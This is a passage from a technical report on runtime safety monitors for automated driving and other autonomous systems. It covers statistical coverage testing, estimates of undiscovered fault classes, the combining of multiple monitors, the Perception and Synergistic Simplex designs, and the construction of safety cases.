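A monitor with a true coverage of 99 per cent catches *n* independent faults in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. A test with 299 faults and no misses therefore supports a coverage of at least 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the monitor misses one fault, the test needs 473 faults in total to support the same claim.

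| Detection coverage to show at 95% confidence | Independent faults needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

In the invented example, raising *c* from 0.99 to 0.9999 prevented 0.6 failures per million hours, but showing that *c* is 0.9999 takes 100 times as many faults as showing that it is 0.99. Even the 299 faults needed to show 0.99 are hard to collect on the road. At 60 dangerous missed-object failures per million hours, collecting them would take about five million hours of driving. Developers could include harmless misses, which are far more common, but the monitor may perform differently on them.

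The faults also have to be independent, and faults in successive video images are not. If a network misses a pedestrian for three seconds at ten images a second, it produces 30 wrong lists, but they count as one fault. Ten such pedestrians give 300 images but only ten faults. If the monitor catches all ten, the test supports a coverage of only about 74 per cent, rather than the 99 per cent that 300 independent faults would support.

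Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway together in either the training or the validation set, because a random split would have put near-copies in both. If each of the 16 scenes in the Waymo test of *Perception Simplex* counted as one independent trial, the absence of misses would support a coverage of only about 83 per cent.

The test faults must also resemble those the car will meet. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to set a maximum failure probability and check it statistically, but they acknowledge that such checks depend on how testers sample the inputs. Purely random sampling is representative, but DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that it may use almost the whole budget on safe cases.

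Testers can instead test dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this. If half of the test encounters are in fog but only a tenth of real ones are, each foggy result gets a weight of 0.2 and each clear one a weight of 1.8. This requires knowing how often fog really occurs, and it cannot correct for conditions missing from the tests.

### Fault classes that nobody has found

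The term λ₀ includes classes that engineers know but have not covered, and classes they have never seen. They can estimate the rate of the unseen ones from how often new classes still appear. *STADS* (2018), a statistical framework for software testing, borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. It relies on the *Good–Turing estimator*, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. The probability that the next observation belongs to a new class is about

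*f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ the number of classes seen exactly once. Suppose engineers have sorted 200 dangerous failures of the invented car and found four classes with a single failure each. The next failure then has about a 4/200, or 2 per cent, chance of belonging to a new class. At 100 failures per million hours, unknown classes contribute about two.

The estimate leaves out failures that nobody noticed, because they never entered the log. It assumes that the future resembles the past, which stops being true when the fleet moves to a snowy city. It also depends on how narrowly engineers define the fault classes, since narrower definitions leave more classes that appear only once in the log. The estimate does not measure how much harm an unknown class would do.

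Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends a simpler measure, the rate at which surprises arrive. If developers are really looking for surprises and find few, they can expect few in the near future. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses statistics to look for missing causes of error. If known conditions explained all the errors, a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 50 of 1,000 scenes by chance. A much larger number suggests an unlisted condition.

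Finding new classes may not reduce the danger much. Suppose that unknown classes cause ten dangerous failures per million hours in each of two fleets:

- In one fleet, there are ten unknown classes, and each occurs once in a million hours. After a million hours, the developers have probably met about six of them. If they fix those, about four failures per million hours remain.
- In the other, there are 1,000 unknown classes, and each occurs once in 100 million hours. After a million hours, the developers have met about ten. Fixing them all leaves 9.9 failures per million hours.

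Both fleets have about ten failures in the first million hours, but the repairs make only one of them much safer. The developers of the other fleet could at least see the problem from the Good–Turing estimate, which would be high because nearly all of that fleet's failures would belong to classes seen once. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls such a distribution heavy-tailed and warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

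Engineers can also put an upper bound on the total rate of dangerous failures without naming the fault classes. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. For example, three million hours without a dangerous failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the total rate is below one per million hours. This takes a lot of driving, and the evidence weakens whenever the software or the streets change. Kodiak, which develops self-driving lorries, describes a risk assessment in which a lack of evidence counts against the system. That is a sensible rule for λ₀, because it stops developers from treating unexplored conditions as safe.

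A car with many rare fault classes will keep meeting some for the first time on the road. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) therefore argues that the car needs to detect when it is facing a surprise. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs attempt this but raise many false alarms. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for such cases, but adds that the industry must get serious about how effective it is.

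## How are further monitors added to a system that already works?

To add a monitor for another class of fault, engineers have to connect it to the existing software, give it a computer to run on, and measure how often it fires before letting it control anything. With several monitors, false alarms add up and protective actions can conflict, so engineers also have to check each new monitor against the existing ones.

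### Connecting the monitor

The lidar monitor in *Perception Simplex* needs the network's list of objects and the driving software's control commands. Bansal and colleagues call this the only explicit requirement on the main software, and it is easy to meet in open-source driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware. Each program in these systems publishes its results on a named channel that any other program can read, so the monitor can get the list without any change to the network. The monitor must also sit between the planner and the brakes so that its command can override the planner's.

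An added monitor should run on its own processor so that a crash in the main software doesn't stop it. The lidar program is light enough for this, since an existing version processes 169,600 readings in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small embedded computer.

The table gives the computing times that Bansal and colleagues measured in their simulation, leaving out time spent waiting for input.

| Step | Average | Worst case |
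|---|---|---|
| Main software: finding objects | 69.4 ms | 128.6 ms |
| Main software: combining the results | 0.9 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Monitor: finding obstacles | 7.3 ms | 38.4 ms |
| Monitor: comparing, assessing the risk and overriding | 0.4 ms | 9.8 ms |

The monitor is much faster than the network, which helps it brake in time but can also make it mistake a delay for a missed obstacle. When a new obstacle appears, the lidar program usually reports it about 60 milliseconds before the network does. In a test without artificial faults, the car braked briefly for an obstacle in the next lane that the lidar program had found and the network had not yet. The monitor could wait for the network's list from the same scan, but this would lengthen the worst case by about 0.09 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 metres.

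Bansal and colleagues also assume that data passed between the layers are always fresh and never lost. Engineers have to enforce this in an existing car, for example by time-stamping every list and rejecting old ones. A stale list is dangerous because it may still contain an entry for a van that has driven away. If a new obstacle is in the same place, that entry could match it, and the monitor would then not brake.

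### When the main software is one network

Some newer driving systems are *end-to-end*, meaning that a single network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Such a network might not output a list of objects.

A monitor can then check only the result. It projects the car's path and brakes if that path meets an obstacle that the lidar detects. This check also catches bad plans for obstacles that the network did detect, but it makes false alarms more likely. For example, when the network is about to steer around a parked van, the current steering angle may still point at the van, so the monitor needs the planned path too. The rule for releasing the brakes in *Perception Simplex* no longer works, because it depends on the obstacle appearing on the network's list.

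TransFuser++, the end-to-end network that Bansal and colleagues use in *Synergistic Simplex*, is a better case because it outputs detected objects and lane boundaries. But a list of detected objects from such a network is weaker evidence than one in a conventional system, where the planner has no other information about the street. The part of the network that chooses the path may not use the list, so the car could detect a pedestrian and still drive as if the road were empty. TransFuser++ also has no input that a monitor could use to mark a place to avoid.

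### A trial without authority

Before a monitor controls anything, engineers can run it during normal operation and record what it would have done. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes how NASA did this with a set of monitors for an eight-rotor drone. The team ran the monitors on computers separate from the drone's commercial autopilot.

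In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. After each flight, the team checked whether the monitors had selected the right response to each hazard or combination of hazards. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, the monitors could change the autopilot's flight mode. The site was empty and the buildings and crowds were simulated, so a wrong decision could not hurt anyone.

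The team kept two safeguards when it gave the monitors authority. A radio-controlled relay could cut power to the added computers and disconnect them from the autopilot. A separate program, developed with formal methods, checked that the autopilot could carry out each command. The program allowed an immediate landing at any time, hovering only if navigation was working, and resuming the planned route only if the pilot also gave permission. It never had to refuse a command in flight, so the evidence that its checks work comes from laboratory tests.

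A recording trial is a good way to measure the false alarm rate. If a car fleet drives 3,000 hours without a false alarm, the rate is below one per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence. The NASA flights do not provide such a rate, because the team staged the hazards to test the responses. A recording trial cannot show what happens after an intervention, such as whether the driver behind brakes in time. Even NASA's second phase tested this only partly, since the pilot took over after each intervention and flew the drone past the hazard.

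As an intermediate step, car developers could limit a new monitor to gentle braking. This makes false alarms less dangerous but removes much of the protection. With the brakes at half strength, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would still hit a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, though at low speed.

### False alarms add up

If each monitor has *λᵢ* false alarms per hour and they fire independently, the total rate is

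*λ* = *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λₙ*

If five monitors each raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours, together they raise one per 200 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this means 50 needless interventions a day, compared with ten for a single monitor. The total is lower if several monitors react to the same cloud of steam, because the car then brakes only once.

To keep the total at one false alarm per 1,000 hours, each of the five monitors could have at most one per 5,000 hours. Showing this for each monitor would take about 15,000 hours without a false alarm. Engineers can instead record all five together and test the total, which takes 3,000 hours without a false alarm from any of them. They would have to repeat the test when they add a sixth monitor.

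It makes sense to set a separate limit on how often monitors may trigger each protective action. Discarding one list of objects does little harm, so a monitor that does only this can fire far more often than one that triggers an emergency stop. Requiring two monitors to agree before the car brakes would not help, because each one looks for a different fault.

### When protective actions conflict

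Two monitors can fire at once and call for different actions. Some combinations are harmless. If one monitor calls for gentle braking because a list is late and another calls for full braking for a pedestrian, the car can brake fully. But if a third monitor detects a lorry approaching too fast from behind, the best response to the lorry might be for the car to keep moving.

NASA's drone uses a fixed order of priority.

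| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails, or less than 200 seconds of flight time remain | Land immediately | 1 |
| The pilot's radio link is lost | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| An obstacle is within about 15 metres | Hover | 3 |

For a possible loss of control, the response depends on the probability of a crash and the number of people below. All the responses are flight modes the autopilot already had, so the team did not have to develop new ones. The order is sensible in one respect, because an immediate landing also depends on the fewest working parts. But it does not account for some circumstances that can matter. For example, a drone with 190 seconds of battery left would land where it is, even above a crowd, although it might have time to reach an empty field.

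NASA researchers developed the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) from the F-16's ground collision avoidance system by adding monitors for other dangers, such as leaving the permitted airspace or losing engine power. EVAA ranks alarms by the harm they are meant to prevent. In *Traveler*, Skoog gives the rule that each module should have only one safety function. Hook and Skoog argue in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor.

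Each EVAA monitor sends a proposed manoeuvre and the consequence of not making it to a component called the Moral Compass. The Moral Compass selects the proposal with the most serious consequence, using rules about when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Another component translates the selected manoeuvre into commands for the existing autopilot. This makes retrofits easier because the monitors need not be rewritten for every aircraft. NASA names older general aviation aircraft as one possible use.

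The ranking can change with the situation, which is an advantage over a fixed table. But selecting a single proposal can still go wrong. Suppose an aircraft is heading for a hill, with another aircraft to its left. If the ground monitor proposes a left turn and the selector chooses it, the aircraft avoids the hill but may hit the other aircraft, although a right turn would have avoided both. To prevent this, each monitor would have to send a list of every manoeuvre it classifies as safe, so that the selector could look for one common to all the lists.

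The evidence for EVAA comes mostly from simulation. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), NASA's report on the project, says the pandemic forced the team to replace flight tests with simulators. By the developers' own assessment in the report, EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards, including situations that could exceed human abilities. The idea has since moved into industry, where Shield AI (2025), a defence company, says it is working with a company led by Skoog to build a system with several monitors for its autonomous aircraft software.

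### Deriving rules and checking them for conflicts

Engineers can also look for conflicts before the machine operates. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), a method from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, derives rules for one hazard at a time and then checks them together. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues introduced it in *SMOF* (2018), and Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, explains the process in detail:

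1. Engineers list the hazards and rewrite each one that a monitor could prevent as an *invariant*, a condition that must always hold.
2. They divide each measurement into a few ranges. Every combination of ranges is a state, and states that violate the invariant are *catastrophic*.
3. They list the available interventions, when each one works and what it changes.
4. A program searches for rules that trigger interventions in *warning states*, from which the machine could otherwise enter a catastrophic state.

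The rules must make every catastrophic state unreachable. They must also be *permissive*, which normally means that the machine can still get between any two non-catastrophic states. Otherwise, the program could meet the first requirement by keeping the brakes on.

Masson illustrates the difficulty with a Kuka factory robot that has an arm on a moving platform. The robot must not exceed a certain speed with its arm extended. If the monitor can only brake, the program finds no acceptable rules. Braking whenever the robot approaches the speed limit is safe, but it also stops the robot from driving fast with its arm folded. When Masson adds a lock that keeps the arm folded, the program finds a solution in which the monitor brakes if the arm is already extended and otherwise locks it folded.

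This matters for retrofits because a finished machine may not have such a lock. Masson warns that a new intervention can require new actuators, or work to make existing ones reliable enough. Otherwise, engineers must accept that the robot can do less or weaken the safety condition. They considered weakening another rule, that the robot must not tilt a box too far while holding it. Without a way to lock the gripper, they could enforce the rule only outside the storage area, where a falling object would do less harm.

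The check for conflicts comes last. Masson demonstrates it on a robot from the company Sterela that measures the brightness of runway lights at night. The hazard analysis covered 1,623 possible deviations from normal operation and identified ten serious hazards. A monitor could address four of them, which led to rules about speed, lost communication, prohibited zones and collisions.

To merge the rules, engineers first have to align the measurements that they share. The speed rule divides speed into three ranges, while the collision rule distinguishes only between moving and standing still, so the combined model has four ranges. Engineers also list pairs of interventions that must never occur together, such as braking and accelerating. For each such pair *i* and *j*, a model checker then tests the condition

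AG ¬(*fᵢ* ∧ *fⱼ*)

where *fᵢ* is true when intervention *i* is active and AG means "in every state the system can reach". The model checker also tests again whether the rules are permissive, since one rule's intervention may block a state that another rule left open. Masson found no conflicts between the Sterela robot's four sets of rules.

The model checker finds obvious contradictions between interventions, but engineers have to foresee the less obvious ones, and five interventions already give ten pairs to consider. The search for rules can also become too large. The Sterela robot's collision rule had 94 warning states, and the program could not find a solution in a realistic time, so Masson wrote the rule by hand and used the model checker to confirm that it was safe and permissive. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists a third application, a robot that feeds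 livestock, and describes later additions that help engineers find out why a set of rules is too restrictive.

SMOF suits incremental work because engineers can derive the rules for a new hazard without changing the old ones. But they have to check the combined rules again, and the result depends on the model's accuracy. For example, if the real brakes are weaker than those in the model, the robot can still reach a catastrophic state.

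### When the network changes

Developers retrain networks often, and a monitor that worked with the old version may not work with the new one. The risk depends on which data the monitor uses. Ferreira and colleagues sort external monitors by whether they analyse the network's input, its internal values or its output. The table covers retraining for each of these three types.

| What the monitor uses | What a new version of the network can change |
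|---|---|
| Input images | Which images count as unfamiliar, and which ones the network gets wrong |
| Internal values | The meaning of every value, so engineers have to record the normal ranges again |
| Output lists over time | How often objects flicker, and therefore the right threshold |
| The output list and a separate lidar | The format of the list, and which missed objects remain for the monitor to catch |

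Monitors that read a network's internal values are the most likely to fail when the network is updated, because two versions can represent the same pedestrian with different numbers. To prevent a mismatch, each monitor can record which version of the network engineers tested it with, and the car can be set not to start a journey if the installed version differs.

Even a lidar monitor can become less effective after the network is retrained, as happened in the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues. Engineers should therefore run recorded drives through the new network and all the monitors before releasing an update. This gives new figures for false alarms and missed faults, although recordings cannot show how the new network would have driven.

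### Letting the two layers cooperate

In most of these designs, the monitor may read the main software's output but must not rely on it. This protects the monitor from the network's faults but also makes it cautious. The lidar monitor in *Perception Simplex* has no lane information, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex*, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, is meant to reduce such stops by passing information in both directions between the monitor and the main software.

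#### From the monitor to the planner

When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends the planner the condition that the action violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

The safety proof relies on the car carrying out only three kinds of action: an original plan that passed the check, a new plan that passed the check, and the safety layer's own braking. All three are safe if the check never accepts an unsafe action and safe braking is always possible.

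The proof does not include the time needed to compute a new plan. If replanning takes 0.1 seconds, engineers have to add this to the latency in the formula for the highest safe speed. For the simulated car in *Perception Simplex*, this would lower the limit from about 17.4 to 16.7 metres per second. The small reduction is worthwhile because the car would no longer have to stop behind every obstacle that the network misses.

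#### From the network to the monitor

The other direction is riskier, because a fault in the network could now make the monitor's output wrong. Bansal and colleagues analyse the risk with a *dependency graph*, a diagram in which each point is a function, such as lane detection or planning. The arrows never form a loop, and an arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first and may inherit its faults.

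The graph determines which of the network's outputs the monitor may use:

- An output is *independent* of obstacle detection if no path of arrows leads from one to the other in either direction. Bansal and colleagues put lane detection in this group and allow the monitor to use it.
- An output is *upstream* if a path leads from it to obstacle detection. The monitor must not use it.
- An output is *downstream* if a path leads from obstacle detection to it. Using it would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover, so Bansal and colleagues exclude it too.

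The ban on upstream outputs is meant to keep one fault from defeating both the network and its monitor. Suppose a program crops each camera image before the network looks for objects. If it cuts out a pedestrian, the network misses her, and a monitor that searched only the cropped image would miss her too.

A wrong lane estimate, by contrast, does not cause the network to miss an object. If the network misses an object and the lanes are right, the monitor still brakes when it should, so the original guarantee holds. If both faults occur, the guarantee does not apply in either design, but *Synergistic Simplex* has a higher risk of failure. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the planner fail, *f*₂ the probability that an uncorrected missed object makes it fail, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. When both faults occur, the probabilities of failure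 are as follows.

| Design | Probability of failure | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.5, *f*₃ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.60 |
| *Perception Simplex* | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.36 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk in exchange for fewer needless stops. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison is weak, because engineers cannot specify and test a neural network the way they can brakes. A small lane error may also be harmless until a monitor relies on the lane lines. If the lines are off by a metre, a pedestrian in the car's lane can appear to be in the next one. *Perception Simplex* would brake, but *Synergistic Simplex* might only release the accelerator.

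#### The experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, with a stationary obstacle, clear weather and no other traffic. To imitate a missed object, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. With the lane information, the monitor braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignored the rest. They ran each combination ten times.

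| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| *Perception Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in the next lane, lane information raised the share of completed routes from 10 to 70 per cent. In the remaining runs, the car braked because the obstacle seemed to extend slightly into its lane. If the two designs were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 50 experiments. But the runs repeated one simple scene, so they do not show how much lane information would help in ordinary traffic. The completed runs with lane information took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone, which exceeded the safe speed.

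TransFuser++ cannot accept conditions from the monitor, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, in the nuPlan simulator. With an obstacle in the car's lane, 29 of 39 runs finished the route because the planner changed lanes early enough. In CARLA, no such run had finished, but those runs used different driving software and ended as soon as the car stopped. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the planner and the test rules. Nobody has yet tested both directions together in one car.

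#### A shared cause inside one network

The definition of independence rules out a path between lane detection and obstacle detection, but it does not rule out a common source with paths to both. In TransFuser++, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. If low sun disturbs the network's early layers, the network may miss a pedestrian and misplace the lane lines in the same image.

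The fault then reaches the monitor through the lane estimate. The ban on upstream outputs was meant to block this kind of route, since the shared layers are upstream of obstacle detection. The definition allows it because it covers only the connections between lane detection and obstacle detection.

The theorem remains correct, because it doesn't cover cases where both outputs are wrong. But it may cover fewer of the missed objects than it seems to. Suppose the lanes are wrong in 1 per cent of images. If the two kinds of error were statistically independent, the guarantee would cover the 99 per cent of missed objects for which the lanes were right. If one missed object in ten had a cause that also corrupted the lanes, the guarantee would cover only about 89 per cent.

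The experiments could not reveal this problem because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection and created the missed objects by replaying commands, which does not affect the lane output. A better test would collect real images in which the network misses an object and measure the lane error on them. If the error is larger than usual, engineers could take the lanes from a stored map and a separate positioning system, or let the monitor ignore an obstacle only when the map and the network both place it outside the car's lane.

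## How is a safety case built when each monitor covers only part of the danger?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a hierarchy in which one main claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as tests and proofs. For the car, the main claim might be that on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, it causes no more than a stated number of dangerous failures per million hours. No single monitor can support this claim, so the argument has to account for both the dangers the monitors cover and those they leave out.

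### The argument for the car

The claim can rest on five premises:

1. Engineers have identified the classes of fault that can cause serious harm.
2. For each class with a monitor, the monitor detects the fault while there is still room to act.
3. The protective action prevents the harm and does not cause another.
4. The network and its monitors rarely fail together.
5. Dangerous failures in all the classes without a monitor are rare enough.

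When a dangerous failure belongs to a class without a monitor, only its rarity limits the danger. A failure in a monitored class causes harm only if the monitor misses it or the protective action fails. The safety case needs a separate premise about the network and monitor failing together, because a monitor that does well in its own tests may do badly on the errors the network makes in use.

| Premise | Evidence for the car | Main gap |
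|---|---|---|
| The dangerous classes are known | Hazard analysis, crash investigations, searches for new classes | Nobody has a complete list for driving |
| The monitor detects the fault in time | The lidar proof, measured computing times, tests with artificial faults | The proof assumes clear air and obstacles that do not approach |
| The protective action is safe | Braking tests, false alarm rates from recorded drives | Recordings do not show how the driver behind reacts |
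| The network and monitor rarely fail together | Separate sensors and computers, tests on real misses by the network | Joint failures are rare, so tests contain few of them |
| Unmonitored failures are rare enough | Driving without dangerous failures, estimates of undiscovered classes | The driving takes too long, and the evidence weakens with every software update |

The weakest premise in the safety case is that unmonitored failures are rare enough. Engineers can test a monitor by creating the fault it is meant to detect, but they can't create faults that nobody has thought of. They have to rely on data from driving to show that such faults are rare, and that takes a great deal of driving.

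Bloomfield and Rushby give the rate of fatal accidents in the United States as a little over ten per billion miles. They consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, although they expect the public to demand more. At 25 miles per hour, a billion miles takes 40 million hours. (They print the target rate as 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is 16 times too high.) A developer would need about 120 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car meets this target. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take 33 years to accumulate those hours.

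Earlier verification can make each test hour stronger evidence of safety. If engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give it roughly an even chance of surviving another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the same *n* hours justify expecting another 10*n* if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the system contains no dangerous fault. Engineers could reach such confidence in a simple lidar monitor through proofs and code review, but not in a large neural network. The safety case therefore relies most on testing for the neural network, where each test hour provides the least evidence.

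### How much does the argument have to claim about the network?

Bloomfield and Rushby want monitors and backups to secure the system with "few or no assumptions" about its learned parts. One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. The safety case then needs no claim about the network that flies the aircraft.

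Winther and Fredriksen (2025) take a similar position in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They describe a plant with an existing controller and an independent safety function, such as the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers add a learned controller and a monitor that returns control to the existing controller when the plant starts to behave badly. The safety function still protects people, so the monitor only has to prevent needless shutdowns. The only new claim the safety case needs is that the additions cannot interfere with the safety function.

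If the plant has no independent safety function, the design becomes a Simplex architecture with the old controller as its backup. Engineers then have to show that the monitor hands over control in time, that the old controller can keep the plant safe after the handover, and that neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen still consider this workable for many systems, depending on how fast the system can change state.

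Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, which studies a trained model that estimates how much charge a car battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the battery may overcharge, overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate before the battery overheats uncontrollably.

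But the estimate can also fail as any sensor can, for example by sticking at a plausible value, drifting by a constant amount or oscillating. Skoglund and colleagues assign some of the standard checks for these errors to the monitor and several to the model. Their general rule is that the complex component still has to meet some of the safety requirements unless a monitor can intervene in every one of its failure modes.

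A safety case can rely on guards alone when they can measure every dangerous condition independently and have a safe response to each. The aircraft in its airspace and the plant with a separate safety function both meet these requirements. Designers can sometimes change a task to meet them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, and Winther and Fredriksen suggest laying a cable in the road for cars to follow, but neither idea helps a car that has to use ordinary streets.

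Skoglund and colleagues are right about those streets. The lidar monitor covers much of the requirement to avoid missed objects, but no monitor covers the requirement to stop at red lights. Engineers therefore have to set a maximum error rate for red lights and show that the network meets it. In the invented example with 100 dangerous failures per million hours, two monitors left 28.4, of which 20 came from classes without a monitor. For about 70 per cent of the remaining danger, the safety case would thus depend on claims about the network alone.

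Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this for cars. They say automatic emergency braking does not provide full assurance, and cite a study that sorted 5.9 million human-driver crashes into 37 categories. They also give the opposing view, that the cause hardly matters in the last second because the car can only brake or swerve. The argument is a good one when a simple sensor can measure the obstacle, but it fails at a red light if a building hides the crossing traffic, because there may be no room left to stop by the time the sensor detects the other car.

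Their own proposal is a set of verified guards, each for a narrow range of conditions. In dense traffic, for instance, the car could rely on radar and emergency braking, while on a motorway a camera system without machine learning could look further ahead and slow the car. Another verified component would recognise the conditions and select the guard. This resembles adding monitors one fault class at a time, but divides the problem by situation. The safety case would need the extra premise that the car always recognises its situation.

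### When the monitor may be perfect

The premise about joint failures is hard to support with tests, but probability theory helps somewhat if the monitor is very simple. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed the argument for systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Their example is Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The second system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might be free of faults.

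Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails when the plant needs it, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel has any design fault that could ever make it fail. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex channel fails.
3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is already settled before the emergency begins. A difficult emergency can make the complex channel more likely to fail, but it cannot put a fault into the simple one.
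4. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore *p*A × *p*B, and the system fails no more often than that.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels is wrong because the same fog can make both fail. Here the second number is the probability that the second channel has a flaw, which fog does not change. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, likewise multiply only when the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

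The people who assess the system may still have doubts that affect both channels, for instance about whether the requirements are right. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes, which gives a bound of about

*C* + *p*A × *p*B

With their values of 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*A and 10⁻² for *p*B, the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 emergencies. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because *C* would not change.

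For a monitor that watches a continuously running component, the bound becomes a rate, *M* + *F* × *p*B, where *F* is the component's failure rate and *M* is the rate of failures from mechanisms the component shares with the monitor. In the car, *M* would also have to include conditions that the lidar proof doesn't cover, such as objects that reflect too little light.

Suppose the network causes 60 dangerous missed-object failures per million hours, 5 per cent of them in such conditions, and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. Then *M* is 3 and the bound is 3 + 57 × 0.01, or about 3.6 failures per million hours. Cutting the chance of a flaw to 0.1 per cent would lower the bound only to about 3.1, so engineers would gain more by dealing with the conditions that the proof leaves out.

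The product is also an average over engineers' uncertainty. Within the conditions of the proof, there is a 99 per cent chance that the monitor misses nothing and a 1 per cent chance that it misses up to 57 failures per million hours. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so any flaw would be present in all of them.

A safety case needs a separate claim about false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby consider a monitor with a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect useful against missed failures. Where a false alarm is dangerous, they want that chance to be much smaller, such as one in a million, unless tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. This matters for a monitor that can trigger an emergency stop in traffic.

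#### What perfection leaves out

A monitor that works exactly as specified can still do the wrong thing if it checks the wrong property. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as designed, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

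Littlewood and Rushby therefore do not call a monitored property "perfect". How well it matches the real danger varies between situations, so engineers have to measure its reliability. They recommend taking the property from the safety case, not from the component's requirements. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks still held plenty. The computer in charge had calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks could have warned the crew early. For the car, the equivalent monitor would check for solid objects within the stopping distance rather than whether the network's confidence is high enough.

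The argument is almost no use for a learned monitor. A trained network that recognises dangerous images will certainly get some of them wrong, so *p*B is close to 1 and the bound is about the same as the failure rate without a monitor. Such a monitor may still prevent many failures, but engineers have to show this by testing both networks together.

### SMIRK, a worked safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, where it assists a human driver on country roads. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and rules reject impossible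 results such as pedestrians in mid-air. If all the checks pass, the car brakes at full strength.

The anomaly detector compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. It rejects the image if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, because a large error suggests the image is unlike the training data.

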